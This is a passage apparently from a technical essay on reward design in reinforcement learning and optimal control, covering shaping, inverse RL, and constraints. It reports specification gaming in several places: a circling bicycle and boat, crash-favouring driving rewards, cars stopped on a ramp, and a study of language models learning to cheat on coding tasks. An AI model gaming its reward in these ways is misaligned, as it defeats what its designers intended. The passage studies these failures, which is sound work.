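1 + 0 + 0.81 + 0 + 0.6561 + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) = 5.26

Walking up to the last square and pacing there is better still, at 5.74. The bonus was meant to lead the learner to the goal, but the best policy now never reaches it. Klassen (2016), in a lecture on *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, gives a similar example with a bicycle and notes that a simulated rider did learn to ride in circles.

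The bonus pays for every step forwards but charges nothing for a step back. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, the paper on which the lecture is based, showed how to fix this. The designer gives each state a number Φ(x), called its *potential*, and adds to the reward for moving from x to x′

F = γΦ(x′) − Φ(x)

If the potential is minus the distance to the goal, the bonuses for the three steps forward are 1.2, 1.1 and 1, and the bonus for a step back from the second square to the start is −0.7.

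| Reward | Walk to the goal | Pace at the start |
|---|---|---|
| Goal only | 0.81 | 0 |
| Goal, plus 1 for each step nearer | 3.52 | 5.26 |
| Goal, plus potential-based bonus | 3.81 | 3.00 |

The potential raises both returns by exactly 3. To see why, add up the discounted bonuses along any path:

[γΦ(x₁) − Φ(x₀)] + γ[γΦ(x₂) − Φ(x₁)] + γ²[γΦ(x₃) − Φ(x₂)] + …

Each γᵗΦ(xₜ) appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, except the first, which appears only with a minus sign. The sum therefore telescopes to −Φ(x₀) if γᵗΦ(xₜ) goes to zero. The learner can't influence this sum because it depends only on where the run started.

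Klassen points out that shaping changes the value of every policy, good or bad, by the same amount, −Φ(x), so a policy within 0.01 reward units of the best stays exactly as close to it. A learner that stops slightly short of the optimum therefore loses nothing extra from the shaping.

#### What happens at the end of a run

If the run stops at step T, the telescoping sum has one term left over, γᵀΦ(x_T), so the potential of every final state should be zero. The negative distance to the goal meets this condition because it is zero at the goal.

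Suppose the designer subtracts 2 from every potential, including the goal's. With a discount factor of 0.9, this adds 0.2 to the reward of every step, but the learner collects it only until the run ends. Pacing is now worth 5.00 and reaching the goal 4.35. In the theory of discounted problems, the learner stays at the goal forever and keeps collecting 0.2 per step, which would restore the original difference between the two values, but most programs end the run at the goal.

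Final states with different potentials can change the optimal policy even without a discount. If a pit that ends the run has a potential of 3 and the goal has a potential of 0, the agent in effect receives a bonus of 3 for falling into the pit rather than reaching the goal.

#### Is a potential necessary?

Ng and colleagues also proved that, conversely, any change to the reward other than positive scaling or adding a difference of potentials can make a worse policy optimal, unless one assumes more about the task.

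Without discounting, differences of potentials add up to the same total along every route between two states. If some other bonus gives two routes different totals, one can invent a task in which the route with the larger bonus is slightly worse, but the bonus makes it the preferred route.

Other bonuses can still be harmless in a particular task. In the corridor, a bonus of b for each step nearer the goal doesn't change the best policy as long as b is below about 0.27. With b = 0.1, walking to the goal is worth 1.08, while the best kind of pacing is worth 0.57. But if the goal were worth 0.3 instead of 1, the same bonus would make pacing the better choice, because walking to the goal would be worth only 0.51. The practical argument for using a potential is that the designer doesn't have to know such thresholds, which are very hard to calculate for a robot.

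#### The best possible hint

Because no potential changes the optimal policy, the designer can choose one just to make learning easier. Ng and colleagues tested distance-based potentials in a grid where each move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction. They estimated the number of steps left as the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, and used the negative of this estimate as the potential. A rough estimate like this can substantially reduce learning time.

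The estimate works because it is close to the optimal value function. With costs, the shaped cost is c + γΦ(x′) − Φ(x), and *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, points out that using the optimal cost-to-go as the potential makes the new optimal cost-to-go zero everywhere. On the cart with r = 1, the optimal cost-to-go is 1.618x², and the shaped cost becomes

x² + u² + 1.618(x + u)² − 1.618x² = 2.618(u + 0.618x)²

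This is the squared distance from the correct push, multiplied by a constant. A learner could now ignore the future and minimise the cost of each step. The perfect potential turns a long-run control problem into something very close to supervised learning, but the designer has to solve the control problem to find that potential.

In Q-learning, potential-based shaping has the same effect as starting from a different table. If one learner gets the shaped rewards and another gets the plain rewards but starts with every entry Q(x, u) higher by Φ(x), the extra terms add γΦ(x′) − Φ(x) to the second learner's update, which is the bonus the first one receives. Given the same experience, both tables change by the same amounts, and the extra Φ(x) doesn't affect which action has the highest value in a state. So potential-based shaping fits Sutton and Barto's advice after all, because it is equivalent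 to putting the designer's knowledge into the initial values.

### From a policy back to its cost

The half-distance policy has a total cost about 3% above the optimum for x² + u², but it is exactly optimal for x² + 2u². If a person pushes the cart half the distance every time, we can't tell from their pushes whether they are making a small mistake or just dislike effort more.

Bellman and Kalaba (1963), in *An Inverse Problem in Dynamic Programming and Automatic Control*, asked which cost functions lead to a given optimal policy, and solved some simple cases. Rudolf Kalman took up the question for linear systems with quadratic costs in 1964. For the cart, one can solve the formula for K backwards:

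r = (1 − K)/K²

Not every policy that brings the cart to rest is optimal for a cost of the form x² + ru² with r at or above zero. Each K between 0 and 1 is optimal for a different positive r. K = 1.5 also brings the cart to rest, overshooting by half the distance each time, but it would need r = −0.22, which rewards effort.

That restriction is the source of the stability margins of linear-quadratic regulators in continuous time. According to Molander and Willems, in *Synthesis of State Feedback Control Laws*, Kalman showed that every such regulator satisfies an inequality, from which the margins follow. In the earlier example, where x changes at the rate ax + u, the policy u = −kx is optimal for the cost qx² + u² when

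q = k(k − 2a)

If a is positive, a stabilising k below 2a would need a negative q. This is why the optimal k was more than twice the minimum needed for stability.

Without restrictions on the cost, every policy is optimal for some cost function. For example, the cost (u + 1.5x)² makes K = 1.5 optimal, with a total cost of zero, because it penalises only departures from that policy.

#### Inverse reinforcement learning

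Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for Markov decision processes. They wanted to work out what a person or animal is trying to achieve, and to train learners from expert behaviour. A reward has an advantage over a copied policy because a learner can use it to work out what to do in states the expert never visited.

Suppose there are finitely many states and the reward R(x) depends only on the state. Oh, in a lecture on *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derives the condition for a policy π to be optimal in a few lines. Since the present reward is the same whatever the action, the policy's action has to lead to next states that are, on average, at least as valuable as those any other action leads to. In matrix form, with one row per state,

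(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0 for every action a

P_π and P_a contain the transition probabilities under the policy and under action a, and (I − γP_π)⁻¹R is the policy's value function. The inequalities are linear in R, as *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) stresses, so a program can search the set of solutions efficiently.

Many reward functions can make the same policy optimal. One is always R = 0, for which every policy is optimal. In a version of the corridor, the learner must move at each step until it reaches the goal, where it stays and receives the goal's reward forever. Walking to the goal is optimal if only the goal gives a reward. It is also optimal if the last square before the goal gives a reward of 1 and the goal gives 0.95, because the learner can't stay on that square. So the state with the highest reward need not be the one the policy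 leads to.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by as much as possible. This is a sensible way to avoid R = 0, but I see no reason to expect real motives to have this property. Later work often keeps the whole set of rewards that make the observed policy optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) calls this the *feasible set* and notes that even exact knowledge of the expert's policy doesn't determine the true reward. *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines the set as the rewards under which no action has a positive advantage over the expert's policy.

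#### Why the choice of reward matters

Any reward in the set that doesn't leave ties is enough to reproduce the policy in the same system, but these rewards can give different policies when the system changes. For example, the half-distance policy is optimal for both x² + 2u² and (u + x/2)². If the cart gets a motor twice as strong, so that x′ = x + 2u, minimising the first cost reduces the push to −0.37x, while minimising the second keeps it at −0.5x.

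Apart from a factor of 4, the second cost is the first one shaped with its own optimal cost-to-go, 2x². Shaping is guaranteed to preserve the optimal policy in every system when the bonus depends on the state that the cart actually reaches. Here the bonus is written in terms of u, which builds the old motor's strength into the cost, so the bonus is wrong for the new motor.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, worked out exactly how much a policy reveals when the demonstrator's choices are partly random. They assume that the demonstrator maximises reward plus λ times the *entropy* of the policy, a measure of how random it is. Better actions are then more likely but never certain:

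π(u | x) = e^((Q(x, u) − V(x))/λ)

If the demonstrator takes one action 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, the first action's value must be higher by λ ln 4, about 1.39λ. A demonstrator who always took the best action would show which action was better but not by how much.

This still doesn't separate immediate rewards from later ones. For any function v(x) whatsoever, the reward

r(x, u) = λ ln π(u | x) + v(x) − γE[v(x′)]

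produces the observed policy, with v as its value function. One can see how much freedom this leaves by counting. With 10 states and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find. The policy supplies only 30 independent numbers, because the four probabilities in each state add up to one. The missing 10 are the values of v.

Cao and colleagues show that observing the behaviour a reward produces under two different discount factors, or in two sufficiently different environments, determines the reward up to an added constant. In the example, the two policies give 40 equations for 20 unknown values. They also point out that many inverse reinforcement learning methods tacitly set v to a constant, which amounts to assuming that the demonstrator doesn't look ahead.

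Control engineers have the same trouble with quadratic costs. *Inverse Continuous-Time Linear Quadratic Regulator* (2025) notes that the scale is always undetermined, since multiplying all the weights by the same number leaves the controller unchanged. For the toy cart, that is the only ambiguity as long as the cost has the form qx² + ru². A cart with velocity has more. Let v be the velocity and let the force u change it. In continuous time, the costs

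x² + v² + u² and x² + xv + v² + u²

have the same best policy. Since v is the rate at which x changes, the integral of xv over the whole run is −½x(0)² whatever the controller does, provided that the cart ends at zero. *Structure and Conditioning in Finite-Horizon Continuous-Time Inverse Linear Quadratic Regulation* (2026) finds such "potential-shaping" ambiguity whenever a system has fewer actions than state variables, as most machines do.

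### Penalties and hard limits

A designer who wants to limit something can put a penalty in the cost or state the limit as a separate constraint. Schoellig and colleagues use separate constraints in their general control problem, which has an objective to minimise and conditions g(x, u) ≤ 0 that every step must meet.

The optimal policy will incur a penalty whenever the benefit is large enough. Suppose no push may exceed 2 in magnitude. With r = 2, the policy meets this limit from x = 4, but from x = 8 it pushes −4. To keep the push within the limit from x = 8, the designer has to raise r to 12, which lowers K to 0.25 and makes the cart move sluggishly from every position. Under the original cost x² + u², correcting even a small error then has a total cost 50% above the minimum.

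With a constraint, the designer can keep r at 1. From 8, the best policy pushes −2 three times, taking the cart to 2, and then uses the usual −0.618x. The limit slows the cart only where that formula would exceed it. *Linear, Quadratic Optimum Control* recommends the penalty approach, with a weight large enough to keep the motor within its range under normal conditions. That approach made sense when designers wanted one formula for all states, and it still does if the controller has to be very simple.

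When a total is limited, a suitable weight in the cost function may give the same policy as the constraint. If the cart starts at 4 and the sum of u² may not exceed 7.2, minimising the sum of x² gives the same policy as setting the weight r on u² to 1. But the right weight depends on circumstances such as the starting position. From 8, the same limit would require r to be about 20. A designer who knows the permitted total but not the weight would do better to state the total and let the solver find r.

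Rare accidents make the difference more serious. Suppose a shortcut saves a robot 5 units of cost but carries a 1% risk of a crash. If the penalty for a crash is 100, the expected penalty is only 1, so the best policy takes the shortcut. The penalty would have to exceed 500 to prevent this, or 5,000 if the risk were 0.1%. If the designer's real requirement is that the risk stay below some level, it's easier to state that level.

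There may be no policy that meets the constraints, a problem familiar from model predictive control. The designer can then limit the probability of a violation or use a penalty instead.

### What one number can leave out

Sutton and Barto's *reward hypothesis* is that one can think of all goals and purposes as maximising the expected total of a single number received over time. They say this has proved flexible in practice, and the range of examples supports this, though some cases fit the hypothesis awkwardly.

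Some constraints cannbe replaced by a penalty in the reward. Suppose a delivery robot has a fast route worth 1 with a 2% risk of an accident, and a slow route worth 0 with no risk. Its owner permits an average risk of 1%. The best permitted policy is to choose the route by a fair coin toss each time, which earns 0.5 on average. No penalty for accidents makes this the only optimal policy. If the penalty is below 50, the robot should always take the fast route, and if it is above 50, always the slow one. At exactly 50, all policies are equally good, including always taking the fast route, which exceeds the permitted risk.

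Adding up rewards for several goals can also rule out a compromise. Mannion, Devlin and colleagues, in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, describe learners that receive a separate reward for each objective. Suppose three plans score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on two objectives. For any weights that add up to 1, one of the extreme plans has a weighted score of at least 5, while the compromise scores 4 and so never wins. A person might well prefer the compromise if a zero on either objective would be a disaster. In this case, the designer can still use a single number if it scores the whole outcome by its worse objective instead of adding the two.

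Finally, the reward may depend on something that the state leaves out. Suppose there is one state and two actions, and the designer doesn't care which action the learner picks as long as it keeps picking the same one. If the reward depends only on the action, the designer must give both actions the same reward to make them equally good, but then switching between them is as good as sticking to one. Including the previous action in the state solves the problem, since the designer can then penalise a switch.

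## What policies learn from hand-written rewards

Learners don't always find the optimal policy for their reward. When one misbehaves, comparing the reward it earned with what the intended behaviour would have earned helps identify the cause. If the misbehaviour earns more, the reward specifies the wrong goal. If it earns less, the learner failed to find a better policy, either because the reward gave it too little to learn from or because the reward suited a different algorithm or simulator.

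### A bicycle and a boat

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and then ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away, and it learned to ride in circles. If the reward is one point per metre gained, each lap of a circle with a radius of 25 metres earns 50 points, because the rider gets 50 metres closer to the goal before moving 50 metres away again. If the goal is a kilometre away, 20 laps earn as much as reaching it, and the rider can keep circling to earn more. A potential-based bonus would have subtracted the 50 points as the rider moved away.

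*Faulty reward functions in the wild* (OpenAI, 2016) describes a learner trained to steer a boat in the racing game CoastRunners. Players score by hitting targets along the course, not by making progress around it. OpenAI used this score as the reward, assuming that it would reflect how well the boat raced. The learner found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing, and it steered the boat in a large circle, timed to hit them just as they came back. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

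Google DeepMind (2020) describes the targets as a shaping reward that changed the optimal policy. That description fits the bicycle example better, because Randløv and Alstrøm added their bonus to help the learner reach a goal. OpenAI used an existing score designed for people, who already know they are supposed to finish the race.

### Driving rewards that favour a crash

Two anecdotes don't show how common such mistakes are. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers on reinforcement learning for self-driving cars and studied ten of them closely. Only one of the ten fully described its learning problem, so Knox and colleagues had to write to the researchers for the missing details.

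For nine of the ten papers, it was possible to compare the total reward for a car that stays parked with the total for a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination. Seven of the nine reward functions gave the car that crashes a higher total.

A designer can easily write such a reward by accident. Suppose a car earns 1 point per kilometre on a 10-kilometre route and loses C points in a collision. Staying parked earns 0, and crashing halfway earns 5 − C. With a penalty of 3, crashing halfway earns 2 points more than staying parked. A penalty of 100 makes parking better than crashing halfway, but driving still earns more than parking if the car covers more than 100 kilometres per crash. In general, the break-even point is C kilometres per crash, so a designer who wants at most one crash per million kilometres needs a penalty of a million points.

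Knox and colleagues calculated this break-even point for the nine published rewards and compared it with estimates for human drivers. Even under the strictest reward, a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as a legally drunk 16- or 17-year-old in the United States would score higher by driving than by staying parked.

These figures describe the reward functions, not the crash records of the trained cars. One of the nine came from a racing video game, where real-world safety standards don't apply. The calculation leaves out discounting, which nearly all the papers used in training. Including it would usually weaken the crash penalty relative to the reward for progress, since the crash comes later.

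A designer might reply that a realistic crash penalty would stop the car from learning to drive at all. If a car that is still learning crashes every 10 kilometres and the penalty is 100 points, it loses a net 90 points over that distance and would score higher by staying parked. Knox and colleagues suggest starting with a small penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves.

Thirteen of the 19 papers also rewarded a style of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. These habits are usually good, but a penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving erratically. One team reported that its cars failed to take the best line around a track partly because the reward kept them in the middle.

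Knox and colleagues found no failure as spectacular as the boat's, perhaps because researchers watch what their learners do and adjust the reward until the behaviour looks right. All eight teams that explained how they designed their rewards worked this way. This method removes failures that show up in testing, but a reward that favours a crash can go unnoticed if the learner happens to drive well.

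### Stronger learners

A flawed reward may do little harm if the learner isn't good enough to exploit it. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, tested what happens as the learner improves. They chose a "true" reward for each of four simulated environments and wrote nine flawed substitutes. They trained neural networks on the substitutes, increasing the number of parameters by a factor of 100 to 10,000, and measured the true reward.

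| Environment | Flaw in the substitute | Did larger networks lower the true reward? |
|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Penalty for acceleration too small | No |
| Traffic | Penalty for lane changes too small | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Average speed instead of travel time | Yes, suddenly |
| Traffic | Speed measured only near a merge | Yes, suddenly |
| Covid policy | Health cost too small | No |
| Covid policy | Political cost left out | Yes, suddenly |
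| Atari game | Smooth movement counts too little | No |
| Atari game | Added penalty for shooting | No |
| Blood glucose | Health risk instead of money cost | Yes, gradually |

In one traffic task, the learner controlled some of the cars joining a highway. Small networks merged these cars, which slowed the traffic slightly, while larger networks stopped them on the ramp. Stopping a car can earn more reward when the reward is average speed. Suppose 20 cars are on the highway and one is waiting to join. If it merges and everyone slows from 30 to 28 metres per second, the average speed is 28. If it stops and the others stay at 30, the average is 20 × 30 / 21, or about 28.6, even though the passengers in the stopped car never arrive.

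Training time and the precision of control mattered as well as network size. In the Atari game, larger networks did no harm, but longer training on the reward that put too little weight on smooth movement eventually lowered the true reward. Finer control over acceleration had a similar effect in the traffic simulation.

Checking whether the substitute and true rewards were correlated would have given little warning, because in most cases they were strongly correlated across runs, even for the policies that exploited the difference. Pan and colleagues also built detectors that compared a new policy's actions with those of a trusted one. Every detector did poorly on at least one task, with less than a 60% chance of ranking a bad policy as more suspicious than an acceptable one, compared with 50% for guessing.

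Some of the "true" rewards are debatable. In the glucose task, the larger networks reduced the patient's risk of dangerously low blood sugar but used more insulin. Pan and colleagues count this as a failure because the extra insulin cost more than the emergency visits it prevented. A patient with good insurance might prefer the larger network. The larger Covid network imposed restrictions early, which kept intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. It scored worse only because the true reward assumed a political penalty for acting before the public could see an outbreak. The traffic results are the most convincing, since hardly anyone would defend leaving a car on the ramp.

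However, a learner doesn't exploit every gap in its reward. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit, built to study how language models learn to cheat. Getting models to cheat through reinforcement learning was harder than expected. EleutherAI suspects that the Qwen 3 models it used don't easily carry cheating over from one problem to another. In tests with supervised fine-tuning, the GPT-OSS models carried it over much more readily.

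### When the right reward is not enough

Rewarding only the final result avoids many of these loopholes. But a learner that never succeeds then gets the same reward for everything it tries, as Chisari and colleagues' robots did without demonstrations.

A more detailed reward doesn't always help enough. In *Eureka*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated five-fingered hand to spin a pen through a sequence of orientations. Training on the whole sequence from the start didn't produce even one complete cycle. When they first trained the hand to turn the pen to random orientations and then continued on the sequence, it learned to spin the pen for many cycles in a row. The reward was the same both times, so the earlier failure came from the search for a policy, not from a wrong goal.

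Designers usually respond to this difficulty by adding hints to the reward, and many do so out of habit. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) watched 30 people trained in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, design a reward for a simple game. Every available algorithm could learn the game from its score alone, but 97% of the participants added something else to the reward.

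The game takes place on a small grid with food in one corner and water in another. The player has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty at each step and can eat only when it isn't thirsty. Eating prevents hunger for one step, and the score is the number of steps without hunger, out of 200. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings, and four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

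Sixteen of the 30 participants submitted a reward whose optimal policy was wrong for at least one placement of the food and water. Most participants had ranked the four situations from worst to best and given them numbers in the same order. One chose −1 for hungry and thirsty, 0.3 for hungry only, −0.35 for thirsty only and 1 for neither. The optimal policy for this reasonable-looking reward is to stay at the water and drink forever.

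The reason is the time spent walking. Suppose the food is nine steps from the water, the greatest distance on this participant's grid. The player eats for about ten steps before it gets thirsty, earning 10 points. It then loses 9 points walking to the water and earns at most 2.7 walking back. That makes 3.7 points in 28 steps, or 0.13 per step. Staying at the water earns 0.3 per step, the reward for not being thirsty. Only 30% of the participants mentioned how rewards add up over time.

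### Rewards tuned to one learner

Booth and colleagues also tested whether a reward that works well with one learner works well with others. They generated 5,196 reward functions for the game and trained Q-learning on each, using different discount factors and step sizes. For each learner, they ranked the functions by the game's true score. The rankings barely agreed, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12 on a scale where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relation.

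One reward function gave 0.1 when the player was neither hungry nor thirsty and −1 otherwise. With a discount factor of 0.8, the learner avoided hunger on about 94,000 of its 400,000 training steps, compared with about 13,000 at 0.99.

Some of the disagreement between rankings may be noise, since each score was an average of only ten runs. For example, one reward scored 232,055 with one deep learning algorithm and 107 with another. Over 30 more runs, the averages were roughly 139,000 and 15,000. A gap picked for being extreme usually shrinks when it is measured again, but this one is still large.

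The participants' rewards had similar problems. Of the 22 who tried several rewards and submitted one that was valid for at least the easiest layouts, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did better with some standard algorithm. One discarded a reward that scored 138,092 with such an algorithm and submitted one that scored 1,031. But the definition of "better" was generous. A discarded reward qualified if it prevented hunger on an extra 2% of steps with any of the three algorithms, and each person had discarded about three rewards, so there were about nine chances to pass that threshold.

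Other algorithms learned to walk with the same survival bonus that led Mania and colleagues' random search to stand still. The effect of a reward can also depend on the simulator. In the Atari game, Pan and colleagues rewarded a plane for staying in the air as long as possible with little shooting. Most of the larger networks learned to fly better, but some learners found a bug that held the plane still at the start of a level while the game clock kept running.

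Booth and colleagues recommend defining the reward twice, once to state the task and once to help the chosen algorithm learn. Designers can then change the training reward freely and still measure every policy by the same standard. This also makes comparisons between algorithms fairer, because a reward tuned for one algorithm puts the others at a disadvantage.

### Rewards written by language models

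Trial and error is tedious for people, but a program can do it thousands of times. Eureka gives the language model GPT-4 a description of the task and the simulator's source code, then proceeds as follows:

1. GPT-4 writes 16 reward functions as computer code.
2. Eureka trains a policy with each one that runs and measures its success.
3. GPT-4 receives the best function, along with a record of how each of its terms changed during training, and writes 16 new versions.

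Eureka repeats this for five rounds and makes five separate attempts, for a total of 400 candidate rewards per task.

Ma and colleagues compared Eureka's rewards with those written by the researchers who had designed the tasks. Across 29 tasks with ten kinds of simulated robot, they reported that Eureka's rewards did better on 83%, with an average improvement of 52%. The 83% seems to include ties, because it matches the 24 tasks where Eureka equalled or beat the human reward (all nine in one set and 15 of 20 in the other).

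The training settings in this comparison had been tuned for the human-written rewards, which put Eureka at a disadvantage. But Eureka also had an advantage, because it could choose among hundreds of candidate rewards using the same success measure that decided the comparison. Given what Booth and colleagues found, some of Eureka's rewards may suit only the algorithm it used for training.

Without feedback on individual terms, the average score on the nine tasks fell by 28.6%. Starting from the human-written reward improved the results on every task where Ma and colleagues tried it, even when that reward was poor. They suggest that people are good at picking which variables matter but less good at combining them into a reward.

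A person still has to define success for Eureka. When Ma and colleagues had someone describe in words what was wrong with a simulated humanoid's running, the revised reward produced a slower but steadier runner. A large majority of the 20 people surveyed preferred it to the runner trained with Eureka's best automatic reward.

#### Watching the robot

The definition of success causes more trouble when it omits how the robot should do the task. Lee, Subramanian and colleagues (2026), in *RDA*, asked for rewards that would make a humanoid walk up to a package and push it gently to a target. With Eureka's reward, the humanoid learned to throw the package. A throw counts as success if the package ends up in the right place, and Eureka's numbers can't show whether the robot threw the package or pushed it.

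Their own system, RDA, uses GPT-5 to divide the instruction into steps, watch videos of the trained robot and score how well it carries out each step. GPT-5 then uses its notes on what went wrong to revise the reward. On 12 tasks with a robot arm, RDA's policies succeeded 90% of the time and scored 0.95 out of 1 for following the instruction. Eureka also beat the human-written rewards, but only RDA solved the hardest task, plugging in a charger. On four humanoid tasks, the human-written rewards largely failed. Eureka and RDA had similar success rates there, but RDA followed the instructions better.

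Part of that advantage may come from how Lee and colleagues measured it. GPT-4.1 judged from videos whether the robot had followed the instruction, and RDA had selected its rewards using similar judgments by GPT-5. If both models miss the same flaw, neither the search nor the final score will reveal it. The example of the thrown package is more persuasive because anyone can see the difference.

Other successors have changed how the search works. *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design* (2026) lists systems that evolve the reward's structure, search a tree of possible changes or use an agent that can inspect the source code. It notes that in all of them the language model must infer which incentive caused a failure. Its own method gives the model direct measurements of which actions the reward favours and how the reward divides credit among cooperating agents.

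These searches take a lot of computation because testing each reward requires a full training run. *MLREF* (2026) tries to reduce the work by reusing parts of rewards. *Act-Observe-Rewrite* (2026) skips reward training and has a language model revise the robot's control code after each trial. By its own account, this gives lower peak performance on tasks that benefit from large-scale training.

Language models now often write better reward code than people do, at least when they can test hundreds of versions in a simulator. But the title of *The End of Reward Engineering* (2026) is rather optimistic, because someone still has to define success, and a strong search will find the gaps in that definition too.

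### Would a planner do the same?

Knox and colleagues dislike the term "reward hacking" because it implies that a learner is at fault for correctly maximising a flawed reward. On this view, the circling boat and the stopped cars result from errors in reward design, not from learning from reward. If so, a planner with an exact model and the same reward should make the same mistakes.

Booth and colleagues' experiment provides direct evidence that it does. They used value iteration, a form of dynamic programming, with the known rules of the game to decide whether each participant's reward was valid. So the policies that failed for 16 of the 30 rewards came from a planner rather than a learner.

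In driving research, Knox and colleagues treat designing a reward as equivalent to designing a planner's cost, and *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends its criticisms to the objective functions in modular driving systems. Pan and colleagues' results suggest that an exact planner could be worse than a learner, because it is the strongest optimiser.

A planner can exploit only what its model contains, though. An engineer's equations for the plane in the Atari game would not include the bug that holds it still, but a planner that searched the game itself could find the bug. A planner with a short horizon may also miss a loophole. If it plans only two seconds ahead, it might steer for the nearest target and never find that circling in the lagoon earns more reward than finishing the race.

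The usual cost functions in control engineering, such as x² + u², also rule out some loopholes. Every step spent away from the target adds to the total cost, so a policy can't gain by going in circles. If the bicycle's cost had been its squared distance from the goal, each lap would have increased the total.

Such costs have a different weakness when a run can end early. Suppose each step costs 1, reaching the goal takes 100 steps, and a crash costs 50 and ends the run. Crashing immediately then has a lower total cost than reaching the goal. To prevent this, the designer has to raise the crash penalty or forbid crashes with a constraint.

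The reply is right that rewards specifying the wrong goal are design errors, but these errors aren't easy to avoid. More than half of the trained participants made one on a grid of at most 36 squares. *Expectation Alignment* (2024) attributes such errors to people's wrong beliefs about the agent and their limited ability to work out what a reward implies, and illustrates this with a three-state planning problem.

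The reply doesn't cover failures where the reward is correct but the learner can't use it. Dynamic programming can handle a rare reward on a small grid because it carries the value of the goal back to every state, and its answer doesn't depend on a learning rate. Planners that approximate this calculation can lose that advantage. If the only reward is 20 steps away and the planner looks only 10 steps ahead, every plan scores zero, and the planner has no better basis for choosing one than a learner that has never reached the reward.

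## Where reinforcement learning and optimal control overlap

A learner and a planner with the same reward and system have the same optimal policy, though neither always finds it. The reward therefore can't distinguish reinforcement learning from optimal control, and researchers have separated the two in several other ways.

### Tracking, optimising and adapting

Sutton and colleagues used two distinctions to place reinforcement learning within control engineering. The first is between *tracking* problems, in which the controller has to keep the system close to a reference, such as a set temperature or a planned path, and *optimisation* problems, in which it has to minimise a total cost without being given the best path. The second applies when the dynamics are partly unknown and the controller has to adapt. *Indirect* methods estimate a model and calculate the controller from it, while *direct*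 methods adjust the controller without a model.

Suppose the cart's motor has half its expected strength, so that x′ = x + 0.5u, but the controller still uses x′ = x + u. Its task, a tracking problem, is to halve the cart's distance from 0 at every step. At x = 4 it applies u = −2, which moves the cart to 3 instead of 2.

An indirect method estimates the motor's strength from this result. A push of −2 moved the cart by −1, so the strength is 0.5, and the policy u = −x will halve the distance. A direct method uses only the size of the miss. The cart ended 1 unit too far out, which is 0.25 of its starting distance, so the method adds 0.25 to k in u = −kx, raising it from 0.5 to 0.75. The next updates give 0.875 and 0.94, and k approaches 1. The direct method never estimates the motor's strength, but it does depend on knowing which way a push moves the cart, because if the motor were wired backwards,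 every update would increase the error.

If the task is instead to minimise x² + u², an indirect method can put the estimated strength into the Riccati equation, which gives u = −0.78x. A direct method can try different values of k and compare the total costs. Here are common methods of each type:

| | Indirect | Direct |
|---|---|---|
| Tracking | Self-tuning regulator that keeps re-estimating the system | Model-reference adaptive control |
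| Optimisation | Estimating transition probabilities, then dynamic programming | Q-learning, actor-critic methods |

Sutton and colleagues called reinforcement learning "direct adaptive optimal control", meaning that it learns to optimise performance without first estimating a model of the system. Most adaptive control research at the time dealt with tracking, in which the system follows a reference trajectory, and the few adaptive methods for optimisation were almost all indirect, relying on an estimated model. But many tasks have no reference trajectory. The designer of a walking robot may not know how its limbs should move, but can specify that it should go forward, keep its balance and avoid damage.

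A controller can also track a good reference without being optimal. Halving the distance at each step was nearly optimal for the old motor, but the weak motor needs twice the effort to produce the same motion. From x = 4, this motion has a total cost of 42.7 with the weak motor, while the optimal policy's cost is 41.0.

### Competing definitions

In their 2018 textbook, Sutton and Barto define reinforcement learning by the problem it addresses and count any method that solves that problem as a reinforcement learning method. They therefore consider all work on optimal control to be "in a sense" work on reinforcement learning. They concede that this feels a little unnatural, since most optimal control methods need complete knowledge of the system. But dynamic programming, like learning, often reaches its answer through successive approximations.

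In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning* (2018), Recht describes reinforcement learning as using past data to better manipulate a dynamical system in the future, a definition that also covers adaptive control. Bertsekas treats much of reinforcement learning and optimal control as approximate dynamic programming. One can approximate the value function and look ahead from it, or approximate the policy directly.

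Vernade and colleagues think that many of the differences between the two fields come from assumptions and priorities, not from fundamentally different problems. Control researchers usually expect a new method to come with a certificate, a proof that the running system will be stable or safe. Reinforcement learning researchers look more at benchmark scores and at whether a method scales to complex tasks. A proof covers untested states only if the real machine satisfies its assumptions, whereas a benchmark needs no such assumptions but covers only the conditions in the test.

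The period of learning matters too. A policy gradient method aims for a good final policy, and nothing in that aim prevents it from breaking the machine on the way. Some theorists instead minimise the regret added up over the whole period of learning:

Regret(T) = Σ ( V(π*) − V(πₜ) )

The sum runs over the first T rounds, and πₜ is the policy in round t. A long series of bad policies raises regret, but one crash may add little to a large total, so low regret doesn't guarantee safety. In their overview of learning-based control, Schoellig and colleagues list no built-in guarantees for model-free reinforcement learning. They list guarantees of stability and constraint satisfaction for methods that learn a model with a known error bound.

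These definitions can all be useful, but the 1991 label has become too narrow. Plenty of current reinforcement learning is indirect, because it learns a model and plans with it.

### The same ideas under other names

Vernade and colleagues note that model-based reinforcement learning differs from system identification because the learner usually models only what helps with its task. For example, a learner that has to hold the cart near zero can tolerate bad predictions far from zero.

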